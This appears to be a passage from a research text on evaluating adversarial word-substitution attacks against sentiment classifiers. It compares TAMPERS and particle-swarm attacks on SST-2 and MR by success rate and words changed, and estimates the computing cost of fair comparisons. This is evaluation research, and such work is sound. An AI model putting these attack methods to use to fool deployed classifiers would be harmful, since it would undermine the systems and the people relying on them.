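| Test set | Attack | Success rate | Words changed | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | TAMPERS | 92.7% | 10.4% | 84.9 |
| SST-2 | Particle swarm | 90.9% | 19.8% | 82.2 |
| MR | TAMPERS | 89.7% | 8.3% | 85.9 |
| MR | Particle swarm | 93.8% | 20.3% | 81.8 |

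On SST-2, TAMPERS succeeds slightly more often and does less damage by both measures, so it is the better attack in this test. On MR, its success rate is 4 points lower, but it changes fewer than half as many words. A researcher could find out which attack is better on MR by limiting both to the same percentage of changed words, or by tuning both to a success rate of 90%.

### The cost of a fair comparison

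Combining these remedies takes a lot of computation. Suppose a researcher tunes an attack on four targets, trying 20 settings on 200 reviews per target, and then tests the chosen settings on 1,000 reviews with three retrained versions of each target. Tuning requires 4 × 20 × 200 = 16,000 attacks on individual reviews, and testing requires another 4 × 3 × 1,000 = 12,000.

Morris and colleagues report that the genetic and particle-swarm attacks can take more than four days for 1,000 IMDB reviews. At that speed, 28,000 attacks would take at least 112 days for each method. MR sentences are shorter, but *Generating Textual Adversaries with Minimal Perturbation* gives an average of 134 seconds per sentence for the genetic attack, so the same experiment would still take about 43 days.

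The work can be split across several machines, and some of it can be avoided by storing the target classifier's earlier outputs. Genetic searches often produce the same altered text more than once, and storing these outputs made TextAttack's version of the genetic attack about five times faster. The easiest way to reduce the work is to attack fewer reviews, and Morris and colleagues used only 100 for IMDB. With a success rate near 80%, the margin of error for 100 reviews is about 8 points, which is small enough to distinguish the genetic attack from TextFooler in their results but too large to rank attacks that are only a few points apart.
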